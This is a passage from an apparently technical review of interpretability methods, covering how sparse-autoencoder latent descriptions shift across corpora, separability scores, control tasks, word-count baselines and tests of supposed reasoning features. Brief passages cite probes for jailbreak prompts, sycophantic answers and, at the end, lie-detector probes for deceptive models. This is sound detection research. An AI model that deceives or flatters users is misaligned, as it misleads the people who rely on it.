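SAE latents also help because they can be zero on an entire corpus, which leaves no top passages to misread. A BERT neuron has ten top sentences in every corpus, even if its activations there are low. In 62 percent of Bolukbasi and colleagues' comparisons between two corpora, the ranges of the top ten activations didn't overlap, so the top sentences in one corpus would have ranked below those in the other. Combining the corpora before ranking would solve part of the problem for neurons too, but it wouldn't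 help in the other 38 percent of comparisons, where the top activations were similar in strength.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested how much the choice of texts still matters. They scored descriptions of SAE latents in two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, using four corpora: the Pile, C4 (general web text), Wikipedia and computer code. They also varied the random choice of passages, the model that wrote the descriptions, and the wording. To measure consistency they used the intraclass correlation:

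ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features is how much one feature's score changes when, for example, the corpus changes. An ICC of 1 means that each feature always keeps its score, and one near 0 means that a feature's score under one condition says almost nothing about its score under another. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. In each cell, the first number is for Pythia and the second for Apertus:

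| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random choice of passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Model that wrote the description | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Rewording a description had little effect on simulation and detection scores, but changing the passages changed the scores of individual latents almost completely. Fuzzing scores were sensitive to the wording as well. When only the random choice of passages changed, fuzzing scores were more consistent than the other two, but their consistency was still poor.

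A latent's score can differ between corpora for good reason. A latent for legal language may have a clear pattern in contracts and only scattered activations in computer code. But this can't easily explain the results for the Pile and C4, which both contain general web text. The ten latents with the highest simulation scores in one overlapped with the top ten in the other less than two random sets of ten would have. One weakness of the ICC is that it is low whenever the latents differ little in quality, even if each score changes only slightly.

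These results seem to conflict with those of Paulo and colleagues, who found that the choice of corpus hardly mattered. But they compared medians over many latents, and van der Ben and colleagues also found fairly stable averages. The mean detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across the four corpora. An average can stay the same while individual latents change rank, so it may be safe to compare the averages of large groups of latents but unsafe to pick out the ten best.

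The descriptions stayed similar by automatic measures of meaning, even when their scores changed. This differs from the BERT illusion, where the interpretation changed from songs to dates. However, two short descriptions can be highly similar by these measures and still differ in an important detail, so the result doesn't establish that the latents kept the same meaning.

### The same image model, explained with two datasets

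Research on images found the same dependence on data. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used two collections of labelled images to explain one model, which classifies scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields. The collections were ADE20k, with 19,733 images, and Pascal, with 10,103. A method called NetDissect labelled each neuron with a concept that strongly activated it. The two collections produced very different labels for 60 of 123 neurons. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

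The researchers also trained two directions for each of 32 concepts, one on each collection. The directions detected their concepts well, with a mean AUC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. Yet the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the collections caused this. Dogs, for example, appear in 12 percent of Pascal images but only 0.5 percent of ADE20k images.

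The result for directions should carry over to probes on text, which can also rely on whatever accompanies a concept in their training data.

The result for neuron labels applies less directly to descriptions of SAE latents. NetDissect can only choose from concepts that people have labelled, so a neuron may get a poor label because the right one isn't on the list. A language model can use any words in its descriptions, but it is limited by the passages it reads. The finding that about half the neurons changed labels comes from one image model and one pair of collections, so it can't serve as an estimate for SAE latents. To get a comparable figure for text, researchers would have to describe the same latents separately from each corpus and test each description on the other corpora.

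## Why do separability scores differ between word-level and sentence-level datasets?

A separability score measures how much a feature's activation differs between concepts. Fereidouni and colleagues computed it on two datasets that label words and three that give each text one label. The label unit explains little of the variation in scores. For their largest SAE, the average is 0.61 on both kinds of dataset, while scores on the three text-level datasets range from 0.446 to 0.709. The number of classes, how researchers read the activations, and a special rule for latents that are active on only one concept can all change the score.

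### Overlap between lists of neurons

Fereidouni and colleagues began with a simpler measure, the overlap of salient neurons. For each concept in a dataset, they listed the 80 neurons with the highest mean activation. They divided the number of neurons that appeared on all the lists by the number that appeared on at least one. In Gemma 2 2B, the overlap was about 38 percent for parts of speech and nearly 9 percent for DBpedia, a collection of encyclopaedia entries sorted by subject. An SAE with about 16,000 latents reduced the overlap for parts of speech to about 18 percent.

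The part-of-speech dataset has 4 classes and DBpedia has 14, so their scores don't show that neurons mix up word-level concepts more. Adding a class can lower the overlap between the classes' lists of neurons but can never raise it. Suppose two lists of 80 neurons have 60 in common, so the overlap is 60 of the 100 distinct neurons. If a third list contains 40 of those 60 and adds 20 new neurons, the overlap falls to 40 of 120. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan et al., 2025) reports an overlap of more than 60 percent in GPT-2 with only two classes, positive and negative film reviews.

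Overlap also doesn't measure how strongly a shared neuron activates on each concept. Haider and colleagues found that a neuron's activations on one concept usually form a bell curve, and that the curves for different concepts can lie in different ranges. A neuron on every concept's list could therefore still distinguish the concepts. The separability score is meant to capture this by comparing the whole distributions.

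### Deriving the score

Let f₁, …, fₖ be the distributions of a neuron's activations on k concepts, and let M be their average. The entropy H of a distribution measures, in bits, how uncertain a value drawn from it is. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is

JSD = H(M) − (H(f₁) + … + H(fₖ)) / k

The first term is the uncertainty about the activation when the concept is unknown and all concepts are equally likely. The second is the average uncertainty when the concept is known. If the k distributions are identical, knowing the concept doesn't help and the JSD is 0. If they never overlap, the activation reveals the concept completely and the JSD is log₂ k, its highest possible value. Fereidouni and colleagues take the square root, which turns the divergence into a proper distance, and divide by the root of the maximum:

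D = √JSD / √(log₂ k)

The score for a layer is the average of D over all its neurons, or over all the latents of an SAE.

D is the square root of the share of uncertainty about the concept that the activation removes. A neuron with a score of 0.3 removes 9 percent of that uncertainty, and one with a score of 0.6 removes 36 percent. For two bell curves of equal width, D is about 0.40 when their centres are one standard deviation apart and about 0.70 when they are two apart.

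Dividing by the square root of log₂ k keeps the score between 0 and 1, but the score still depends on the number of classes. A latent that is active at one fixed strength on every sports text and zero on everything else scores 1 with two classes. It scores 0.64 with four, because a zero leaves three possible topics, and 0.31 with 14. A neuron that activates at 1 on sports, 2 on business, 3 on science and 4 on world news would score 1 on those same four topics, although most people would say that the sports latent represents a single concept and this neuron doesn't.

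Fereidouni and colleagues add a rule for this case that sets a neuron's score to 1 if all its activations belong to one concept. The sports latent therefore scores 1 with any number of classes. But if the latent is active on even one text from another class, the rule no longer applies, and with 14 classes the score falls from 1 to about 0.31.

That calculation includes zeros in the activation distributions, but the paper doesn't specify whether they should be included. The rule itself must ignore zeros, or a latent that is zero on other concepts could never qualify. If the distributions also exclude zeros, a latent that activates at the same strength on 90 percent of sports texts and 1 percent of other texts would score 0.

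The score can also be 1 when no single threshold separates a concept from all the others. In the example with four levels, no single threshold isolates business, because its value lies between those of the other topics. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) makes the same distinction for whole activation vectors. It tests whether a flat boundary can separate each pair of concepts, then applies the stricter test of whether one can separate each concept from all the others together.

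### The scores on five datasets

Fereidouni and colleagues computed the scores for Gemma 2 2B and for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, along with SAEs for both. The Gemma SAE in this table has about 65,000 latents, of which 93 are active on average:

| Dataset | Label on | Classes | Gemma | Gemma SAE | DeepSeek | DeepSeek SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | word | 4 | 0.343 | 0.600 | 0.367 | 0.597 |
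| Named entities | word | 7 | 0.308 | 0.621 | 0.325 | 0.698 |
| AG News (topics) | text | 4 | 0.366 | 0.709 | 0.366 | 0.698 |
| Emotions | text | 6 | 0.322 | 0.446 | 0.291 | 0.643 |
| DBpedia (subjects) | text | 14 | 0.405 | 0.680 | 0.436 | 0.718 |

Fereidouni and colleagues call the last three datasets sentence-level, although a news item or an encyclopaedia entry can have several sentences.

With one of the four Gemma SAEs tested, the two word-level scores differ by 0.021, while the sentence-level scores span 0.263. The other three also show a wider spread among the sentence-level datasets. The scores don't cluster by label unit, as they should if the unit were the main influence.

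The pattern reverses for the DeepSeek SAE, where the word-level scores differ by 0.101 and the sentence-level scores span only 0.075. So sentence-level scores don't always vary more. Most of the change comes from the emotions dataset, which scores 0.446 with one SAE and 0.643 with the other. The texts and labels are the same, so the model or its SAE must cause the difference.

In an earlier version of the paper, which had no word-level datasets, Fereidouni and colleagues reported scores of 0.392 and 0.219 for two collections of film reviews labelled positive or negative, using the same Gemma SAE. The sentence-level scores in that version therefore ranged from 0.219 to 0.692. A smaller SAE scored 0.386 on the collection where the Gemma SAE had scored 0.219. Word labels would appear to give far higher scores than sentence labels if the comparison used film reviews, but lower scores if it used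 news topics.

### Which activation stands for a sentence?

The scores for the sentence-level datasets also depend on which token the researchers read, or how they pooled the activations. The appendix gives the dataset sizes, the number of histogram bins and the layer, but not how the researchers obtained a value for a sentence. They seem to have used one value per text. For example, the appendix lists a single activation of 20.15 for one latent on a news item about a software contract that Microsoft and Dell won.

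In the experiments on removing concepts, the model names the class of a text or word, and activations are changed only at "the token corresponding to the model's output label". The separability scores may use activations from the same position. If so, the researchers read activations for both word-level and sentence-level datasets at the point where the model gives its answer, without pooling over the text.

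That would also change what a high score means. The activations come from the model's last layer, just before it outputs the next token. A latent that separates sports from business there might mainly help the model produce one answer rather than the other, without being active on the sports words in the text. The released code might show which position the activations were taken from. Until someone checks, we can't use the scores to compare how features respond to individual words and to whole sentences.

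### One latent with four different scores

A worked example shows how much pooling could matter. Suppose a latent is either on (1) or off (0), and is on for half the tokens in texts with a concept and for 2 percent of the tokens in other texts. Suppose also that tokens are independent and that we pool by taking the maximum over all n tokens of each text. The latent's value for a text is then 1 if it was on for at least one token and 0 otherwise.

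With n = 1, the latent is on for 50 percent of the examples with the concept and 2 percent of the others, or 26 percent on average. The entropy of a yes-or-no event with a probability of 0.26 is 0.827 bits. For 0.5 it is 1 bit and for 0.02 it is 0.141, which average to 0.571. The JSD is therefore 0.827 − 0.571 = 0.256. There are two classes, so log₂ k is 1 and the score is √0.256, or about 0.51. The same calculation for longer texts gives:

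| Tokens per text | Texts with the concept where the latent is on | Other texts where it is on | Score with the maximum | Score with the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2% | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 97% | 10% | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 100% | 64% | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 100% | 98% | 0.09 | 1.00 |

The latent is the same in every row. With the maximum, the score peaks at six tokens and then falls because false alarms make the two kinds of text more alike. With the mean, the score keeps rising because the share of active tokens settles near 50 percent in one kind of text and 2 percent in the other.

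A study that used the maximum could therefore find that sentence labels give higher scores than word labels for short sentences and lower scores for long ones. Neither result would indicate whether the model represents words or sentences more clearly.

### Classes, sample sizes and rare latents

The choice of classes matters because the score depends only on the distinctions the labels make. A latent for positive feelings can separate joy from anger but not joy from love, so it will score lower on a dataset that contains both joy and love than on one that has only joy and anger. News topics such as sports and business are easier to tell apart, which may help explain why AG News scores well. A latent for legal language might score low on AG News because the dataset has no such class. If two concepts usually occur together, as in the experiments with correlated labels, the score also can't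 show which one the latent responds to.

A small sample can raise the score by chance. Suppose a neuron's activations have the same distribution for two concepts, spread evenly over 2,048 bins. If a researcher collects ten activations for each concept, the two sets will probably share no bins, so they will look perfectly separable.

Larger samples reduce the problem but may not remove it. For a neuron that responds equally to four classes, with activations spread evenly over 2,048 bins, chance alone gives a score of about 0.15 with 100,000 texts and about 0.40 with 16,000. The emotions dataset has 16,000 training texts, and the other four have 100,000 to 120,000.

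Fereidouni and colleagues also use 2,048 bins, but they describe a method that smooths the histogram, and real activations gather in fewer bins, so the effect on their scores is probably smaller. The effect also can't explain why emotions scored lowest with the Gemma SAE, since a small sample should raise its score. A simple way to measure the effect would be to shuffle the labels and compute the score again, because any separability that remains is due to chance.

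Rarely active latents are a more serious concern, because of the rule that gives a score of 1 to a latent whose activations all belong to one concept. A latent that is active on only one text in the whole dataset meets this condition automatically. If it is active on r texts, chosen at random from k equally common classes, the probability that they all come from the same class is

k × (1/k)ʳ = 1 / kʳ⁻¹

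For two texts, that is 25 percent with four classes and about 7 percent with 14. Such a latent gets the highest possible score even though it may be unrelated to the concepts.

The rule can help SAEs but hardly ever ordinary neurons, which are almost never exactly zero. Suppose 30 percent of an SAE's latents score 1 for this reason and the rest average 0.45. The layer's score is then 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.45, or about 0.62. That is close to several of the SAE scores in the table, although most of the latents are only slightly better than the base model's neurons. (The 30 percent and the 0.45 are invented.)

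The same concern applies to comparisons between SAEs. When two Gemma SAEs had the same number of latents, the sparser one scored higher on all five datasets. On parts of speech, it scored 0.600 with 93 active latents, while the other scored 0.549 with 197. Fereidouni and colleagues take this as evidence that sparsity makes concepts more distinct. It may, but sparser SAEs also tend to have more latents that are rarely active. In the removal experiments, the researchers exclude latents active on less than 10 percent of a concept's texts, but they mention no such limit for the score. Reporting the score with and without these latents would show how much of the difference they cause.

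### Does the score predict selective removal?

Fereidouni and colleagues do have evidence that the score is related to something useful. They tried to remove one concept at a time by suppressing activations, then measured how far the model's accuracy fell on that concept and on the others. Their measure of selectivity is

selectivity = drop in accuracy on the target concept − average drop on the other concepts

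They used four methods that partially suppress activations. Their own method scales an activation x to (1 − π)x, where π is the estimated probability that x came from the target concept. If π is 0.75, for instance, a quarter of the activation remains. The method leaves x unchanged if it is more than 2.5 standard deviations from the concept's mean.

Across both models, all the SAEs and all five datasets, the separability score had a correlation of 0.771 with the average selectivity of the partial suppression methods. The correlation was 0.657 for full suppression, which sets whole neurons to zero. The researchers expected this difference because only partial suppression can use separate activation ranges.

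Part of the correlation arises because the base models score low on both separability and selectivity, while the SAEs mostly score higher on both. Across the 25 SAE-dataset combinations alone, the correlation calculated from the paper's figures is only 0.56. That is still a clear positive relation, but the 25 points come from just five datasets and aren't independent.

Separability and selectivity can be only loosely related. With the largest and sparsest Gemma SAE, the two word-level datasets, parts of speech and named entities, have nearly the same separability, 0.600 and 0.621. But the average selectivity of the four partial methods is 0.21 for parts of speech and 0.50 for named entities. Emotions has a lower separability, 0.446, but its selectivity of 0.22 is slightly above that of parts of speech.

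Selectivity also depends on how accurate the model was before the intervention. With the DeepSeek SAE, the emotions dataset has a fairly high separability of 0.643 but a selectivity of only 0.09. Every method lowered accuracy on the target emotion by the same amount, 0.098, probably because the model classified only about a tenth of those texts correctly to begin with and so had little accuracy to lose.

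The correlation compares averages over whole layers, so it doesn't show that a particular latent with a high score is a good one to suppress. It also can't show whether a latent represents French or only French nouns, because intervening on either kind of latent might work equally well.

### Scores that need no concept labels

Some researchers see the need for labels as the main weakness of such scores. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, make this criticism of the separability score and of the Feature Monosemanticity Score from *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (2025), which measures how adding or removing features changes the accuracy of a concept classifier. (A feature is monosemantic if it responds to a single concept.)

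An existing alternative avoids labels by using another model to measure how similar the images that activate a latent are. Filus and Pokuciński found that the result depends heavily on that model. Two random images had an average similarity of 0.52 according to CLIP but 0.07 according to DINOv3, which was trained on images alone. So the same SAE scored highest with CLIP and lowest with DINOv3.

Their own measure uses only the SAE. A latent counts as active on an image if its activation is above its average in the training data. To score a latent, they take pairs of images on which it is active and calculate

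similarity = (latents active on both images) / (latents active on at least one)

The latent's score is the average similarity over these pairs of images. If one image activates latents for wings, beaks and feathers, and another activates latents for wings, beaks and sky, they share two of the four latents, so their similarity is 0.5. A latent for wings should score high if its images mostly show birds, and lower if they also show aeroplanes and angels.

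Filus and Pokuciński tested the measure on 18 SAEs for each of three image models. They trained a probe to recognise 100 classes of image, set the most important latent for a class to zero and measured the loss of accuracy. SAEs with higher average scores tended to lose more, which suggests that a single latent mattered more to the class:

| Image model | Correlation for the new score | Correlation for the older label-free score |
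|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| CLIP | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| BLIP2 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

The new score did better only for CLIP, the model for which the older score was most inflated. For CLIP, neither score had a significant correlation once the researchers removed 16 or more latents. They didn't test the separability score, so the experiment doesn't show whether label-free scores predict the effects of interventions better than label-based scores.

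Coherence also differs from responding to a single concept. A latent for full stops responds to only one thing, but full stops occur in every kind of text, so the other active latents may have little in common. A latent that responds to both beaks and feathers could score high because the two usually appear together. Filus and Pokuciński recommend the measure especially for natural images, where objects tend to have a typical context.

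Even a score that uses no labels requires a choice of unit. The choice didn't arise in these experiments because each image has one activation vector, but anyone applying the score to text would have to decide whether to compare tokens or documents. As an invented example, suppose the full-stop latent is active at one token in a contract and one in a recipe. Ten latents are active at each of these tokens and eight are shared, so the similarity is 8/12, or 0.67. Over the whole documents, 500 latents are active at least once in each and 100 are shared, so the similarity is 100/900, or 0.11. The latent would look coherent if the score compared tokens and incoherent if it compared documents.

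## When is a difference between two sets of texts only a difference in their words?

Researchers often find features by running a model on texts with a concept and texts without it, then keeping the features whose activations differ most. But the two sets of texts usually differ in their words too. If passages of step-by-step reasoning often contain "wait" and other passages rarely do, a feature that responds only to that word can seem to represent reasoning.

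A common measure of the difference is Cohen's d:

d = (mean activation with the concept − mean activation without it) / pooled standard deviation

By convention, a Cohen's d of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Suppose "wait" occurs in 30 percent of reasoning passages and 2 percent of other passages, and a latent activates at 1 on "wait" and 0 on everything else. If we score each passage by the latent's maximum activation, the two averages are 0.30 and 0.02. The pooled standard deviation is 0.34, so d is 0.83, which is a large effect even though the latent is inactive on 70 percent of the reasoning passages. A noisier latent that tracked reasoning itself, with averages half a standard deviation apart, would rank below it.

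Labels on single tokens would expose the "wait" latent, because it would miss nearly every token labelled as reasoning. But they allow a different mistake, because the same words recur throughout a token-level dataset. A probe for parts of speech can learn that "the" is a determiner and "dog" is a noun, and do well on new sentences made of the same words, even if the activations contain nothing about grammar beyond which word is present.

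### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this kind of memorising. They gave each distinct word a random part of speech and kept it wherever the word occurred, so that "dog" might be an adverb in every sentence. Grammar can't help with such labels. The probe has to identify the word and remember its tag. They then calculated

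selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

They used 45 tags, about 40,000 training sentences and activations from the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

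The three probes are equally good on the real tags, but the large network can learn almost any pairing of words with tags, so its 97.3 percent is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. With the linear probe, ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's small lead may only mean that words are easier to identify from that layer.

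Researchers still use the test. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies it to parts of speech, and the random tags of Bondielli and colleagues, described earlier, work the same way. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) adapts the test to directions. When developers trained four models further on another model's reasoning, the direction separating harmful from harmless requests rotated by 30 to 35 degrees. Tsatsos built 38 other directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and found that they rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation wasn't specific to harm.

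*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks remove ambiguity. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but it has only one tag in the control task, so the ideal solution is a lookup table. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the probed model had random weights. Control-task accuracy therefore depends on how well the activations preserve word identity as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise. High selectivity also doesn't show that a probe uses context, since knowing a word's typical use helps predict real tags but not random ones.

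### Word-count baselines

Control tasks don't carry over to document labels, because documents rarely repeat and there is no list of them to memorise. The corresponding check is a classifier trained only on the words of the text. It usually applies logistic regression to TF-IDF scores, which are word counts that give less weight to words found in most texts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses a strict rule: a probe is evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both this classifier and always guessing the most common label.

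Many probes have little room to outperform a classifier that uses only word counts. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), TF-IDF, a weighted word count, reached an AUC of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and on jailbreaking (attempts to get round a model's safety training). It did worse on sentiment, where "not bad" is positive even though "bad" is negative. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), which tested answers that flatter or agree with the user, TF-IDF's AUC was lower than the activation probe's by 0.01 to 0.03 for a Gemma model and by 0.03 to 0.08 for a Llama model.

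If a probe and a word-count classifier score about the same, that doesn't prove that the probe relies on words, since the two can agree for different reasons when the words and the concept occur together. Even if the probe scores clearly higher, it may be tracking word order or layout, which word counts leave out, rather than the concept.

The TF-IDF baseline is at a further disadvantage when labels are scarce, because it learns its vocabulary only from the labelled texts. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the baseline's AUC on toxicity was 0.904 with about 5,100 labelled texts and 0.836 with 500. If "murder" never occurs in the training texts, TF-IDF can't use it, but a probe may treat it like "kill" because the model gives the two words similar activations. The probe would then score higher even if it detected only alarming words.

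A more direct test changes the concept while keeping the cues. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on harmful requests in *False Sense of Security*. Their probes correctly classified more than 98 percent of new prompts from the same datasets, and a classifier based on word counts got 84 to 100 percent right. They then had GPT-4o make the harmful prompts harmless without changing their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63 to 92 percent of these as harmful. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions, the probes classified 83 to 100 percent correctly. The probes' classifications therefore depended heavily on sentence pattern, probably because the harmless prompts in the training data came from other collections with different phrasing.

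Better training data help, but only partly. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which alarming words occur in both harmful and harmless requests, such as "How can I kill a person?" and "How can I kill a Python process?". Each probe was tested on types of prompt it hadn't seen. The probes reached an AUC of 0.88 to 0.93, which was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the best text classifier. On prompts from another collection, OR-Bench, their lead ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and they flagged 29 to 42 percent of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. They flagged at most 3 percent of ordinary instructions. This suggests that the probes responded to more than individual words, but still partly to whether a prompt sounded harmful.

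### Latents for reasoning, or for "wait"?

Several studies have picked out SAE latents by contrasting reasoning with other text, then interpreted those latents as reasoning features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such latents respond to the reasoning or to the words that come with it.

They set three conditions for a genuine reasoning feature. It must be reliably active on reasoning and much less active on other text. It must not be active on text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore". And it must stay active when a paraphrase changes the vocabulary or style but keeps the logic.

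They used worked solutions to hard mathematics problems (the s1K dataset) and general questions answered step by step as reasoning texts, and the Pile as ordinary text. They took 1,000 texts from each collection, cut each to 64 tokens, recorded each latent's maximum activation in each text, and selected the 100 latents with the highest Cohen's d. The average d of these latents was between 0.68 and 1.04 in the 14 main configurations, which combine three models, several layers and the two reasoning datasets. The invented "wait" latent's d of 0.83 falls within that range.

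For each selected latent, they found the tokens and short phrases on which it was most active in the reasoning texts. They inserted a few of these into 500 ordinary texts and compared the latent's activations with those on 500 unchanged texts. They tried eight ways of doing this, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the text or adding two two-token phrases, and classified the latent by whichever had the largest effect. Adding up the latents in the paper's tables gives:

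| Models | Large effect (d ≥ 0.8) | Medium (0.5–0.8) | Small (0.2–0.5) | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 main configurations | 43.9% | 11.9% | 18.2% | 26.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5% | 17.5% | 26.0% | 25.0% |
| Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | 4.0% | 9.5% | 33.6% | 52.9% |

If we count small effects, between 45 and 90 percent of the latents responded in each main configuration. Chance is unlikely to explain this, even when we take the best of eight attempts, because a d of 0.2 is about three standard errors with 500 texts in each group. But a small effect means little in practice. If activations follow bell curves, a d of 0.2 means that a random altered text scores higher than a random unchanged one 56 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for a d of 0.8. Large effects were rare for Gemma 2, so the experiment doesn't show that most of its selected latents are word detectors.

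The evidence is stronger where the effects are large. Ma and colleagues compared the methods in only one configuration, where putting the tokens at the start worked best for 70 percent of the latents. Activations at those tokens can't depend on the text that follows, so a latent that is strongly active there doesn't need reasoning in the text to activate.

### Counterexamples written by a model

Latents with a negligible response might still depend on a longer pattern, such as a writing style. Ma and colleagues therefore had Gemini 3 Pro study up to 20 of them per configuration. Gemini proposed what each latent detected. To test the proposal, it then wrote ordinary texts with the supposed pattern and paraphrased the reasoning texts that activated the latent most.

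An ordinary text counted as a false positive if it activated the latent at more than half of the latent's highest activation on the original reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if it activated the latent at less than 5 percent of that maximum. Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round and stopped after three valid examples of each kind or ten rounds. It then gave a verdict based on all the evidence.

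Gemini classified none of the 248 latents tested in the main configurations, and none of the 117 tested in the three additional models, as a genuine reasoning feature. One latent was active on passages that planned an answer with phrases like "I needed to" and "then", but also on an invented text telling tourists that they "first need to" cross the jungle and then a river. Another responded to words such as "separately" and "individually", including in a description of packing china.

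Some counterexamples are less convincing. One latent was active on a passage in which the writer considers which areas of AI research to mention. What seems to be its paraphrase simply says that generative AI is advancing rapidly. The topic is the same, but the deliberation has gone, so a latent for deliberation should be inactive on it. A paraphrase of a sum about stickers is a fairer test, because it still subtracts 4 from 7. (Whether directions for crossing a jungle count as reasoning is also debatable, since they do involve a plan.)

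### Why sparsity favours a stable cue

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect SAEs to pick up cues. They model an activation on reasoning text as

h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here v₁ is the direction of a cue, such as "wait", and a is its strength. The vector g stands for everything that varies between ways of expressing the reasoning. It is random and spread evenly over k − 1 other directions, and b sets the overall size of g. Each direction has its own latent, so the SAE could represent the activation perfectly without a sparsity penalty.

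With a penalty of λ on the size of the latents, the best solution moves every value towards zero by λ/2 and sets any value smaller than λ/2 to zero. This mostly removes variation made up of many small values, but a cue with all its strength in one direction can remain.

Suppose a and b are both 1, λ/2 is 0.3, and g is spread over 100 directions. The cue's latent activates at 0.7. Each of the other values has a standard deviation of 0.1, so it must be more than three standard deviations from zero to survive. On average, the SAE keeps 49 percent of the cue's squared length and about 0.04 percent of the rest. If the rest lay along a single direction, the SAE would keep about 60 percent of it. By the theorem, for a fixed λ and b, the part of the rest that survives shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows.

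Unlike in feature absorption, the cue doesn't have to be a special case of reasoning. It only has to occur with it.

The result depends on the assumption that only the cue has a stable direction. If the model also had one direction that was active in all reasoning, whatever the wording, the penalty would not suppress that direction either. The theorem therefore explains how an SAE could miss reasoning that is spread over many directions, but it doesn't establish that the model represents reasoning that way. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments and say that it leaves out much of how SAEs are trained.

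### Would these tests reject a real reasoning latent?

A latent can respond to both a cue and reasoning. Suppose "wait" adds 3 to a latent's activation and reasoning adds 2. The latent activates at 5 on typical reasoning texts, at 3 on ordinary text with "wait" inserted, and at 2 on a paraphrase without the word. The experiment would class it as token-driven because it responds to the inserted "wait". Its activation on the paraphrase is far above the 0.25 threshold for a false negative, but the experiment would not have measured it, because only latents that didn't respond to inserted tokens were tested on paraphrases. For about three quarters of the latents in the main configurations, the experiment therefore shows that a cue is enough to raise the activation, but doesn't rule out that reasoning raises it too.

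A deliberate search for exceptions can also reject a good detector. If Gemini wrote 50 random texts of each kind, a detector that is wrong on 5 percent of either kind would produce at least three false positives and three false negatives about one time in five. With ten texts of each kind, this would almost never happen. The search ended within two rounds for three quarters of the 153 latents in the paper's statistics, so most of these latents failed much more than 5 percent of the time on the texts Gemini wrote. But Gemini chose those texts to exploit each latent's weaknesses, so the failure rate on ordinary text could be lower. Running the same procedure on a feature already known to track a concept across wordings would show whether such a feature can pass.

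Requiring a feature to stay active when the text is paraphrased is reasonable if the claim is that it represents reasoning in general, but this rules out narrower features that could still be useful. For example, a latent for first-person planning would fail if the paraphrase were impersonal. Such a latent doesn't represent reasoning in general, but it detects more than a few words.

The selection of latents may also have favoured those that respond to cue words. A 64-token extract from a long solution may contain little more than a restatement of the problem, and backtracking may be impossible to recognise without the plan that came before it. A cue word such as "wait" takes up one token and fits in any extract. Taking the maximum activation over each extract adds to this advantage, because one strong activation is enough for a high score.

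Besides reasoning, the mathematics solutions differ from general web text in topic, notation and style, any of which could produce a high d. The choice of dataset also seems to have strongly affected which latents were selected. For the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the 100 latents selected with the mathematics dataset were also selected with the general questions. Latents for reasoning in general should have appeared on both lists, even if the two datasets involve different kinds of reasoning.

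Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single latents chosen by contrast. They don't rule out latents that combine a cue with some aspect of reasoning, or reasoning that is spread over many latents or represented nonlinearly. If reasoning is spread out or nonlinear, every latent could fail on its own while a probe on the whole activation succeeded.

Their small steering experiment is inconclusive. When they strengthened three latents, one at a time, accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 37.9 percent to 13.6, 20.2 and 33.3 percent. They describe the changes as minimal or harmful, but two of the drops are large. Steering at twice the latent's highest activation may simply have disrupted the model.

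Later work has treated the result as a warning about how to name latents. Lamsiyah and colleagues, for example, cite it to show how inserted cues and paraphrases can challenge the label "abstract reasoning". Some evidence suggests that how the SAE is trained also matters. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang and colleagues report that an SAE trained on longer spans still detected 66 percent of backtracking passages that lacked the usual cue words, compared with under 5 percent for SAEs trained on tokens.

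### Separating the cue from the concept

Probes for lies have a similar problem, and some of the cues they pick up aren't words. *Position* (2026) found that existing deception probes often flagged honest texts containing sarcasm or recital. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built tests in which true answers come with the opposite of their usual cue.

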